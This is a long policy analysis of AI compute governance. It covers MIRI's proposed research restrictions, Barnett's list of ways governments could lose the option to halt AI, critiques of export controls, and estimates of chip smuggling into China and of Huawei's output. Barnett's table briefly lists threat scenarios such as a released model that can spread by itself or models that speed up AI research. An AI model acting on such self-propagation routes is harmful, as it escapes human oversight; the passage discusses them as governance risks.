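The agreement starts from hardware but also restricts research. It covers research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or sharply reduce the compute needed to train it. It also covers ways of training a model across scattered sites, better methods of making AI chips and more efficient chip designs. Officials would supervise some of this work and prohibit the rest, and member countries could not fund, teach or publish prohibited work. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue if it didn't advance general abilities.

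Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but give three reasons for doing it here. The most basic is that algorithms keep improving. At the threefold yearly improvement they assume, a limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year and fewer than two after two years to provide the same protection. Eventually governments would have to monitor ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt this is possible and consider it wrong in any case.

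Algorithmic progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer reduced the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of normal progress. A similar jump could make the thresholds unsafe with little warning. Researchers might also find a different way to build AI that needs far fewer chips, in which case the agreement would cover the wrong input.

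People who favor secrecy about algorithms could accept all three reasons but disagree about the remedy. MIRI chose to keep its own results private in 2018, but this agreement would make governments responsible for everybody's research. The chip rules would help with that, because inspectors who found an unapproved training method in a run they were monitoring would have evidence of forbidden research. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that work needing only a few people and common computers could escape notice. So controlling chips may not be enough, even for people who want the strictest limits, although chips are the easiest input to control.

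Scher and colleagues accept large drawbacks, including the loss of useful AI, the risk that governments would abuse their new powers, and the end of the American lead. They also say the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. Its technical basis could weaken while governments wait. The thresholds govern training, so they would offer much less protection if existing models could do AI research well enough to speed up progress on their own. Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable of this, but developers have since released much stronger ones.

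A stricter version of the agreement would destroy the chips and close the factories. A country that broke it might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others time to respond. Scher and colleagues decided against this because people would lose the benefits of existing AI. Their version leaves the hardware in place, so a country that broke the agreement could move much faster. The safety of their version therefore depends on other countries noticing in time and being willing to act.

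## The view that control is possible only for a time or costs too much

Some people accept that governments could control AI chips today but still doubt the policy. They have two main reasons, and few hold both. One is that the opportunity will not last. The other is that controls would strengthen foreign rivals, protect a few large companies, or sacrifice too much freedom and too many benefits.

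### Barnett's closing window

MIRI's draft agreement works only while dangerous models need large clusters to train. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), a researcher at MIRI, asks what could end that situation. He looks for events that would prevent governments from halting AI development later if they decide the risks are too high. He wants to preserve that option and isn't asking for a halt now.

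He wants to prevent "catastrophically dangerous" models, meaning those that could directly cause a catastrophe, substantially help someone build a model that could, or be modified to do either. He concentrates on training because it may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while a few are enough to run the finished model.

Barnett describes 15 ways of losing the option, in four categories, and rates how hard each would be to reverse:

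| Category | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware governance failures | None | Governments lose track of existing chips, or of new production | Developers evade the monitoring of chips |
| Weaker training thresholds | Algorithms keep improving; new methods need far less compute, or models gain ability by running for longer | Training spreads across many small sites; limits on research fail | None |
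| Dangerous models | Someone develops one, releases one, or releases one that can spread by itself | None | None |
| Political obstacles | None | Society comes to depend on AI; world politics changes | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; nobody enforces the rules |

All five of the worst entries involve knowledge or software, which people can copy. None involves hardware, although Barnett also writes that very widespread distribution of AI chips might be effectively irreversible.

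The failures can also cause one another. Suppose limits on research fail because scientists move to a country that won't cooperate. Algorithms then keep improving until somebody can train a dangerous model below the legal threshold or on a cluster too small for inspectors to monitor. If the developer releases the model or a thief steals it, governments have to police every small cluster that could run it. If the model can do AI research, the already failing limits on human researchers become much less effective.

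Deleting the model would not solve the problem. Developers normally make many copies during training, on many different chips, and the weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. A government that had destroyed every copy could not prove it to a rival.

The estimates he cites for algorithmic progress range from 3× to 60× a year, so the time available is very uncertain. A model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would fit under MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about four years at the slowest rate and in a little over one year at the fastest.

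Barnett doubts that governments will get a clear warning. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or what a model will be able to do until someone trains it. "We may only know once we have passed a threshold", he writes, so he advises acting early. He recommends that governments find out where AI chips are, require new ones to report their location, encourage small users to rent compute instead of buying chips, and keep chipmaking equipment out of countries unlikely to accept inspections. He also recommends research on monitoring, mandatory reports from AI developers, and talks between the United States and China.

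Barnett makes a better case for the direction of change than for its speed. Chip smuggling, research on training across many sites, and efforts to automate AI research are all under way. But his ratings are judgments, and no one can show that a point of no return lies ahead if it cannot be identified. Like MIRI's agreement, his plan depends on the assumption that existing models cannot yet speed up AI research dangerously, and this assumption could be the first to fail.

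His advice is still reasonable for a government that is unsure, provided the early steps have few downsides. People who think controls backfire dispute that.

### Huang's argument that controls build up rivals

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, thinks refusing to sell chips to China creates the competitor that the US government fears. In his view, Chinese companies buy from Huawei instead, Huawei uses the money to improve its chips, and programmers adapt their software to those chips. Huawei can then sell its technology to the rest of the world.

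Huang made this case repeatedly in May 2025, when a new rule stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip in China and cost it $4.5 billion in inventory. *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips* (Dyos, 2025) quotes him as saying, "Export control was a failure". The following week, he told investors that US policy assumed China couldn't make AI chips, and that this was "always questionable, and now it's clearly wrong" (Fortune, 2025). On the same call, KrASIA reported, he said that whoever led China's AI market was "positioned to lead globally".

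In an April 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he argued that China has plenty of energy, so it can make up for weaker chips by using more of them. He also said that China has about half of the world's AI developers, and that if they build their models to run best on Huawei's chips, American hardware will be at a disadvantage everywhere.

The host, Dwarkesh Patel, replied that by some estimates China can produce only a tenth as much computing power as the United States. Even if China eventually catches up, American companies could use the time to find and fix weaknesses in their software before Chinese developers had equally capable models. Patel also doubted that selling chips would keep customers loyal. Tesla and Apple sold excellent products in China for years, and Chinese companies still learned to compete with them.

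Huang's claims are hard to reconcile. He said that China already had enough compute for the dangers Patel described, but also that Chinese companies bought from Nvidia "because our chips are better". If they are better, selling them gives Chinese developers more computing power now. Controls could still be a mistake, but their critics would have to argue that a stronger Chinese chip industry later is worse than more capable Chinese AI today. Whether it is worse depends on how long the shortage lasts and how much the next few years matter.

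Kok, Yew and Ng (2026), in *Jensen Huang is back*, report that new US rules will probably slow Chinese AI development, and that Tencent and Alibaba have warned of delays. They also report that China is pushing harder for self-reliance, but we can't tell from their reporting how hard it would have pushed without the controls.

China would probably have pushed quite hard to develop its own chips even without American export controls. Nvidia had US licenses to sell its H200 chip to Chinese customers in 2026, but Chinese restrictions kept it from selling the full number they covered, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). The sales came to less than 1% of Nvidia's data center revenue in the quarter that ended in July. Removing American controls would therefore not necessarily win the market back. Nvidia's chief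 executive, Jensen Huang, nevertheless repeated his argument for selling chips to China to Congress that December, saying that "we cannot make the same mistake we made with 5G".

In *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, sees the Chinese government's attitude as a reason to keep selling chips to China. He points out that Beijing launched a $47 billion chip fund in 2024 and discourages companies from buying Nvidia's products. Those companies had been willing customers, so he thinks American controls help Beijing turn them away from Nvidia. He expects the controls to spread to more of the digital economy, and compares them to the failed American attempt to restrict cryptography in the 1990s. The comparison is weak, because encryption methods, unlike chips, are ideas that anyone can copy.

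Advocates of compute governance accept part of this argument. Sastry and colleagues think that China would find it "incredibly challenging" to build a supply chain without American involvement, but that such a supply chain could eventually make compute harder to govern. Barnett also sees a more dispersed chip industry as one way to lose control.

One response is to restrict chipmaking tools as well as chips, so that a replacement industry grows more slowly. EconoTimes quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, taking this position in July 2026: "We should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China". Politicians often give a simpler answer. At a Senate hearing in December 2026, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that if advanced chips were reaching China, "that door must be slammed shut". *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking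 Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) shows the senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, agreeing that the Chinese military should not have American AI technology. Huang could share that aim and still think that controls help Huawei.

### Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, is more concerned about competition within the United States. In October 2025, he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture is when companies shape regulation to serve themselves, for example by making it harder for smaller companies to compete.

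Sacks was complaining about state AI laws at the time, but he later extended the charge to hardware. He said on a podcast in March 2026 that Anthropic wanted "a permissioning regime in Washington for chips and models". MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative site, quoted the remarks. Under such a regime, companies would need permission to release new models or to sell AI chips anywhere in the world, which he called "excessively heavy-handed".

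Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the original attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. His reply doesn't address the point about competition. Anthropic would benefit if Chinese developers had fewer chips, and Nvidia would benefit from selling them more, so both companies' arguments need checking against other evidence.

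Compute governance advocates have a better answer, at least for startups, which is to set a high threshold. Sastry and colleagues calculated in 2024 that renting enough compute for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost at least $100 million, far more than most startups can afford. They acknowledge that a fixed threshold will cover more of the industry as companies use more compute. Regulators could raise the threshold to spare those companies, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it. A high threshold also doesn't help a chipmaker that needs a license to sell abroad.

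### Power, privacy and lost benefits

Some of the bluntest warnings about compute governance come from its supporters. In *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) write that intrusive measures risk "propping up the powerful, and entrenching authoritarian regimes", and that "some things are better ungoverned". Officials who control access to large clusters could favor their friends or silence opponents. A switch that let a government turn off chips remotely would also attract hackers.

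They respond by proposing legal limits on the regulator. Legislators could specify what information it may request and which companies it covers, protect whistleblowers, and let companies challenge decisions in court. This is a decent answer where courts are independent, but it offers little to people under an authoritarian government, which could use the same tools without the safeguards. Requiring several parties to approve a large training run would prevent any one of them from starting it alone, but it would also let each of them block useful research.

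Sastry and colleagues write that monitoring computation "could reveal private and sensitive information". Companies also worry about leaks, because a rival who obtained a developer's report of how much compute it used would learn what copying its model would cost. The proposed remedy is to check the identity of only the largest customers and rely on records cloud companies already have, such as the type of chip and hours of use. Better technology might eventually let a regulator learn only whether a computation followed the rules. Nuclear inspectors have worked on similar methods for checking warheads without revealing their design.

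The objection about lost benefits is that the freedom to use computers without asking permission has helped the economy grow. Exempting small users and ordinary chips answers this well for a reporting rule, but poorly for MIRI's agreement, which would forbid large new models even if they could help to cure diseases. Barnett answers that people could keep using existing models, and that restraint will mean giving up more later, when society depends more on AI.

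How much benefit is worth giving up to prevent a catastrophe depends on how likely the catastrophe is. People at MIRI fear human extinction, so they accept very large losses to avoid it. Mueller calls an all-powerful superintelligence a "fantasy", so for him even modest losses are hard to justify.

### The questions that divide the three views

People could agree on all the facts about chips and still disagree about how much power a government should have. But much of the dispute between those who think hardware is uncontrollable, those who think it is the easiest input to control, and those who think control is temporary or too costly depends on six factual questions:

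1. **Access.** Can a government keep AI chips from a country that wants them, despite smuggling and rented compute abroad? Supporters of export controls think it can do so well enough to matter. Huang thinks China already has enough chips.
2. **Production.** Can governments slow the growth of price-performance or the compute stock, and would a separate supply chain replace whatever they restricted? How much Huawei can actually make is part of the answer.
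3. **Verification.** Can inspectors find large clusters and check what they are doing without learning secrets? MIRI's agreement depends on this, and so does the reply to the privacy objection.
4. **Algorithmic substitution.** How quickly do better algorithms make up for missing chips? Huang told Patel that Chinese researchers had developed "extremely smart algorithms" because they were short of compute, in which case controls might speed up the progress that weakens them.
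5. **Secrecy.** Can companies or governments stop algorithmic ideas from spreading, and for how long? People who take hardware growth as given rely on secrecy to delay AGI. Barnett's plan needs limits on research to protect the limits on chips.
6. **Delay.** How much later would AGI arrive, after allowing for any compute overhang, the unused hardware that could produce a sudden jump once restrictions ended? A few months might not justify the costs, while ten years might give researchers time to make AI safe.

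## Can AI chips be kept from a country that wants them?

US controls on chip sales to China are the largest real test of whether a government can decide who gets AI hardware. The controls are hard to enforce because Chinese technology companies can pay high prices, their government has little reason to help American officials, and selling a smuggled chip isn't a crime in China. Hundreds of thousands of restricted chips have probably reached China anyway. Even so, China probably has less than a tenth of the world's AI compute.

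### Four years of changing rules

The United States began by restricting chipmaking equipment and sales to particular companies, such as Huawei in 2019. In October 2022, the Commerce Department required licenses to export any chip above certain performance limits to China. One limit was on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia slowed those connections and sold the resulting chips to China as the A800 and H800. A year later, Commerce rewrote the limits to cover both chips and extended the license requirement to dozens of other countries that might pass chips on to China.

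Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new limits. It performs only about 15% as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, but China imported almost $18 billion worth between its launch in 2024 and April 2025. That was equal to about 220,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The Commerce Department then began requiring a license for the H20 too, but relented in July. The Chinese government responded by restricting H20 imports.

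In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, published a *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Nvidia's licenses that year covered the H200, which performs more than six times as many operations per second as the H20, a chip the US government had blocked less than a year earlier.

The Biden administration had also tried to control sales worldwide with its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have sorted countries into tiers with different licensing requirements. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally cancel most of it until November 2026. In the meantime, companies were unsure which parts still applied, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide to the newest rule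 by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

| Date | What the change closed | What it left open or reopened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Unlicensed sales to China of the fastest chips | Versions with slower connections, the A800 and H800 |
| October 2023 | Those versions, and unlicensed sales to dozens of other countries | The weaker H20, and renting chips abroad |
| April 2025 | Unlicensed sales of the H20 | Renting chips abroad |
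| July 2025 | Nothing | Sales of the H20 |
| January 2026 | Nothing | Licensed sales of stronger chips, including the H200 |
| November 2026 | Large-scale renting abroad without a license, and unlicensed sales to most buyers in five more countries | Smaller rentals |

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese developer can use an Nvidia chip without importing it, by renting time on one in another country. For years this was generally legal because the Bureau of Industry and Security did not count providing computing power over a network as an export. It decided this in 2009 and confirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data center in Malaysia could therefore let a Chinese company use chips that Nvidia could not have shipped to that company without a license.

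A US rule in force since November 19, 2026 requires suppliers to get a license before sending advanced chips to a data center if they know it will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the purpose as preventing companies from getting around existing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries".

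"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s.

Suppose a Malaysian data center rents 500 H100s to each of two Chinese companies. Neither company exceeds the threshold, but the data center does, because it provides them with 1,000 chips in total. The operator couldn't avoid the rule by moving half the chips to a second building and running the two as one system, because linked data centers count together. It also couldn't buy the chips for a Malaysian customer and later switch them to a Chinese one, because the rule covers changes of use.

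The Chinese companies might have more success. Morrison Foerster describes the threshold as applying to each data center or linked group. One company could therefore rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators and use 7,000 chips without any operator exceeding the threshold. Training one large model across ten unconnected sites would be difficult, but the company could still use the chips for experiments or serving customers.

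Data centers that already provide this much compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". Those that don't get one would keep their existing chips but risk getting no more, which is serious for a business whose equipment goes out of date in a few years.

The same rule requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because US officials think chips sold there might end up in China. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, describes a quick reaction to the rule. It cites a report by the Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Some data center owners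 with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks have suspended loans for related projects.

These reports cover only the first two weeks, but they suggest that the US government could have made renting much harder at any time since 2022. It still hasn't closed the route completely. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad.

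### How Epoch AI estimates smuggling

Smugglers hide their sales, so every total for smuggled chips involves some guesswork. The most detailed public estimate, from Epoch AI, is that the equivalent of 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI reached this figure by estimating the total in two ways.

The first model covers diversion, Epoch AI's term for chips leaving the legal supply chain. Epoch AI collected allegations from indictments and news investigations in 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed. The alleged cases involve about 157,000 chips, with the computing power of about 282,000 H100s. Two cases account for almost 90% of that computing power.

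The largest case involves several employees of the server company Supermicro. US prosecutors accuse them of sending $2.5 billion of servers to a front company, which passed them on toward China. Prosecutors state in the indictment that $510 million worth reached China, although other passages suggest they believe at least half of the total did. The second case involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia's inspections had found equipment equal to only about 86,000. Epoch AI counts the missing 50,000 as possible diversion. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

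Epoch AI then reduces the total, because some allegations may be false and some chips may not have reached China. It assumes reporting is about 80% accurate and adjusts individual cases further. For Supermicro, it assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion in servers went to China, while for Megaspeed the range starts at zero.

Finally, it divides by the share of smuggling that investigators have detected, which affects the result most. Epoch AI uses a median of about 25% and a 90% interval of 10% to 80%, although a note in the same report gives the upper end as 60%. Suppose that 150,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases reached China. The total would be under 190,000 if investigators had detected 80% of all smuggling, and 1.5 million if they had detected 10%.

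Nobody has measured how often authorities detect chip smuggling. Epoch AI drew on research into other crimes, which found that authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. It expects a higher rate for chips than for drugs because investigators who catch a repeat offender can trace earlier shipments through the company's records. The argument is sensible, but the estimate still depends heavily on an analogy with other crimes. The diversion model gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

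The second model starts with the market inside China. Dealers there can sell the chips openly, so reporters can find and interview them. In the summer of 2024, the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips. One dealer described orders of 200 or 300 chips, and another described a single order of 2,000.

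Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, it assumes 38 to 150 dealers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It allows for larger dealers during the H20 ban, when the Financial Times reported that one had handled almost $400 million of chips. It then adds chips for buyers who arrange their own smuggling, assuming that dealers handle about 82% of the total. The median estimate is 700,000 H100-equivalents, but the interval is wide, from 230,000 to 2.3 million, because both the number of dealers and their sales are so uncertain.

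To combine the models, Epoch AI repeatedly draws a possible total from each and averages the two, giving more weight to the diversion model. Averaging makes the final interval narrower than either model's own. But the models' evidence overlaps, since several cases appear in both and much of the data for each comes from news reports. The interval may therefore understate the real uncertainty.

Two earlier estimates were somewhat lower. Grunewald and Fist, at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 chips to China in 2024, with an interval of 20,000 to 800,000. Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk extended their work to 2025 and reached a two-year total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. The three estimates are closer in number of chips than in computing power, mainly because Epoch AI thinks that more of the smuggled chips were recent models.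 Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be, since Zakaria started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI adapted the CNAS method for its resale model.

### What other counts include

Customs records provide a way to check estimates of chip smuggling without having to catch smugglers. Epoch AI's trade analysis of September 2026 estimated that about a tenth of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in China, whether legally or illegally. That figure doesn't show how much was smuggled, but it limits how large a believable smuggling estimate can be.

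Nanos and colleagues also use trade statistics, in which China reports importing servers from Taiwan worth 75 times what Taiwan reports sending to China. Part of this gap is innocent, because China records where goods were made while Taiwan records where it ships them. A server that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China therefore counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in China's figures. The category also includes ordinary servers, which anyone can export legally.

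The prices of servers reaching China through Indonesia and Malaysia are more suspicious. They average $350,000 to $450,000 each, more than ordinary servers cost, and the average rose sharply in 2026. SemiAnalysis finds at least $11 billion of this trade in 2026. If all of it consisted of eight-chip servers at $400,000 each, that would be about 220,000 chips, not far below Epoch AI's median estimate of 280,000 chips smuggled in all of 2025.

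Using its own supply-chain data, which it sells to subscribers, SemiAnalysis also gives a larger total of more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China. Assuming 1.25 kilowatts for each H100 and its share of the server, that much power would run about 1.2 million H100s. Newer chips do more work per watt, which would make the total higher. The figure is within Epoch AI's interval and may include most of 2026, so the two don't necessarily conflict.

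At the other extreme, C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, counted only what it could trace in records and did not try to estimate a total. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025.

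| Source | What it counts | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Smuggled chips | 2024 | 140,000 chips (20,000 to 800,000) |
| ChinaTalk | Smuggled compute | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | Smuggled compute | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents (290,000 to 1.6 million) |
| Epoch AI's customs analysis | All AI compute that ended up in China | Since 2022 | About a tenth of world sales |
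| Nanos and colleagues | Restricted Nvidia chips in China | Up to 2026 | Over 1.5 gigawatts |
| C4ADS | Individual shipments found in trade records | 2023 to 2025 | 50 shipments worth $13.4 million |

None of the smuggling estimates includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

### Huang's testimony

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, long denied that smugglers were getting the company's advanced chips into China. When asked before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026 whether anyone was smuggling chips, he replied, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", according to a transcript in Decoding Fox News's *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony U.S. Senate Committee* (2026). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) calls this his first public acknowledgement of the smuggling.

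Huang blamed the length of the supply chain. Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which sell servers to data centers and cloud companies, and he said the leaks happened among "our customers' customers' customer", as AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports. In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said Nvidia had developed software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling, but that "no company alone can stop smuggling". He also said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them.

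The senators spent much of the hearing on Megaspeed. Huang told them that Nvidia had compared the chips it shipped with those it found on visits to Megaspeed's data centers and had found no evidence of diversion. But he also said Megaspeed had seemed unwilling to let Nvidia look inside all the boxes, and that Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. According to NPR, he had learned of a US government investigation into Megaspeed in 2024.

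When asked about Megaspeed's affiliates, Huang said that Nvidia was learning about them "through media reports, just as you are", according to Decoding Fox News's transcript of the second hour. An inventory check can't be conclusive if the inspectors can't open every box or don't know every related company. But some chips that appear to be missing may still be in storage, because data centers often store servers for weeks or months before installing them.

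The hearing also covered Huang's undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, and he denied giving her confidential information. His admission about smuggling matters more for judging whether the controls work, because he had a commercial reason to deny the smuggling. His testimony supports the claim that smuggling happens, but he gave no figure that would help choose between the estimates.

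### How much compute China has

According to Epoch AI's figures, public allegations of chip smuggling into China cover about 300,000 H100-equivalents, about a quarter of what China had bought legally or made itself. Without smuggled chips, China would therefore have had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, or between 5% and 6% of the world total of 20 to 22 million at the end of 2025.

Adding the median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents brings China to almost 1.9 million, or about 9% of the total. The share is about 7% at the low end of the smuggling estimate and about 13% at the high end. These are rough calculations from rounded numbers, but 9% fits the customs finding of about a tenth.

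The controls therefore fail to stop a lot of smuggling. About a third of China's compute was probably smuggled, and the high end of the estimate is more than half. The smuggled total was about as much as the American company xAI had at the time, but it wouldn't give any one Chinese developer that capacity, because dealers sold the chips to many buyers.

But export controls that leak can still limit a country's compute. Smuggling increased China's compute by a little over half. The world's compute stock has recently grown 3.3× a year, and at that rate an increase of that size takes four or five months. The extra compute was useful to Chinese developers but left them far behind the United States.

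Prices also suggest that the controls have an effect, because buyers would have no reason to pay a large markup if they could get enough chips legally. Epoch AI reports that dealers may charge one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. In one case, chips worth about $50 million sold for $103 million. Paying double halves the compute a buyer gets per dollar, which cancels about 21 months of improvement at the current rate of growth in price-performance.

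The controls may not account for the whole gap. American companies might have spent far more on AI chips than Chinese ones anyway, and the Chinese government has turned away chips that the United States was willing to sell. The available figures can't show how many more chips China would have bought in a free market.

The figures overstate the gap because Chinese developers also rent chips abroad. According to Hendrix, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports that they remotely use advanced chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. There is no good public total of the chips they rent. Each million H100-equivalents rented abroad would give Chinese companies the use of nearly another 5% of the world's compute, so a few large contracts could provide as much compute as years of smuggling. If officials enforce it, the November rule may limit Chinese developers more than another crackdown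 on smugglers would.

### Weak enforcement and changes of policy

Many of the advanced chips in China arrived legally, though critics of export controls often count every one as a failure. The H20s sold before April 2025, which Nvidia designed to comply with the rules, added up to about 220,000 H100-equivalents, a third of the median smuggling estimate. H200s sold under license were also legal, as were chips rented abroad before November 2026. To keep any of that compute from Chinese companies, the US government would have had to write different rules rather than enforce the existing ones better.

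Smuggling is a failure of enforcement, and enforcement could improve. One broker's $120 million order was so large that Nvidia had to send staff to inspect the site, but according to the reporting Epoch AI cites, they were checking that the equipment was properly installed. Since two cases make up most of the alleged total, closer checks on the largest buyers might stop a lot of smuggling. They might also push it toward smaller dealers, who are harder to find.

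When the US Commerce Department blocked H20 sales to China in 2025, demand for smuggled chips rose. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion worth reached China between April and July. Epoch AI converts this to about 44,000 H100-equivalents, close to what China had been getting from legal H20 sales in an average three months. Some of the smuggling would have happened anyway, so the ban did reduce China's supply, but by less than the lost legal sales.

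Enforcement also depends on how much the government wants it. At the hearing, Elizabeth Warren accused the Commerce Department of approving Nvidia's exports and reportedly silencing investigators looking into Megaspeed. She also said Nvidia had successfully lobbied against stricter export provisions in the previous year's defense bill. These are allegations by a political opponent of the administration. But AP reports that members of both parties now support two bills that would add controls, the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act.

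The United States has never strongly enforced one strict set of rules for long enough to show how well they would work. Its inconsistent policy since 2022 has made advanced chips scarce and expensive in China but hasn't kept them out. A stricter policy would probably make them scarcer, although it would also give China more reason to produce its own.

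## Can the production and growth of AI hardware be slowed?

When the United States refuses to let Nvidia sell a chip to China, Nvidia can usually sell it to somebody else, so the world's total computing power stays the same. To slow AI hardware, governments would have to make companies produce fewer chips, install fewer of them or improve them more slowly. They have seriously tried this only against China. The United States and its allies have kept chipmaking machines and memory from China, which has made Chinese AI chips scarcer and weaker, but the world's supply of AI chips has kept growing fast.

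### How missing machines and memory limit Chinese chips

Chip factories print circuits onto silicon with light, and shorter wavelengths allow finer circuits. China has no commercial extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, because the United States pushed the Dutch government to block a sale in 2019 and export controls have kept them out since. Chinese factories rely on older machines that use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, which has a longer wavelength. The best of these, immersion machines, focus the light through a layer of purified water. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*.

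A factory can make finer circuits with DUV light by printing one layer in several passes, a method called multipatterning. Each pass takes machine time and adds cost and risk. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, uses this method for its 7-nanometer chips. Such labels are now only names for manufacturing generations, with lower numbers for denser chips. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter. TSMC's process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million, and Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold lead through 2030.

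Large chips are also hard to make on an immature process, because a single defect can ruin one. Epoch AI gives the example of a Huawei phone chip with an area of 137 square millimeters. If 70% of these chips work, the same density of defects would ruin most AI chips of 800 square millimeters:

*Share that work = 0.70^(800 ÷ 137) ≈ 0.12*

Huawei has probably made its AI chips smaller for this reason. Its best chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, contained two pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimeters each, many of which reportedly came from TSMC. The Ascend 950, which depends much more on SMIC, has two pieces of about 400 square millimeters each. The 910C is rated at 0.76 H100-equivalents and the newer 950 at only about 0.5. This comparison overstates the 910C's relative performance, because the chip has no built-in support for 8-bit arithmetic and Epoch AI had to rate it on 16-bit arithmetic.

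In 2024, Huawei got around US controls by buying about $500 million of TSMC's 7-nanometer wafers through Sophgo, which Epoch AI describes as a shell company. The November 2026 US rule on renting chips is also meant to make such purchases harder. Factories and packaging companies must presume that certain advanced chips are restricted data center chips if the designer isn't on an approved or authorized list. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule gives them fewer ways to overcome that presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based. The rule will help only if factories find out who is really behind a new customer.

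Memory is the tighter limit for now. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in late 2024, just before US controls on it took effect, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is only starting to produce HBM in volume. Huawei has therefore put slower memory in about half of the AI chips it is making in 2026. These chips are good at reading a user's request, which takes a lot of arithmetic, but worse at writing the reply, which requires fetching the model's weights from memory again and again.

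### Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also nearly seven times as powerful on average, so Huawei's output would provide less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's, or 6% at the top of the estimated range.

| Output in H100-equivalents | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 23 million | Almost 100 million |
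| Huawei, with memory from all sources | 880,000 (under 4% of Nvidia's) | No estimate |
| Huawei, with only Chinese HBM | About 0.5% of Nvidia's | About 1 million (1% of Nvidia's) |

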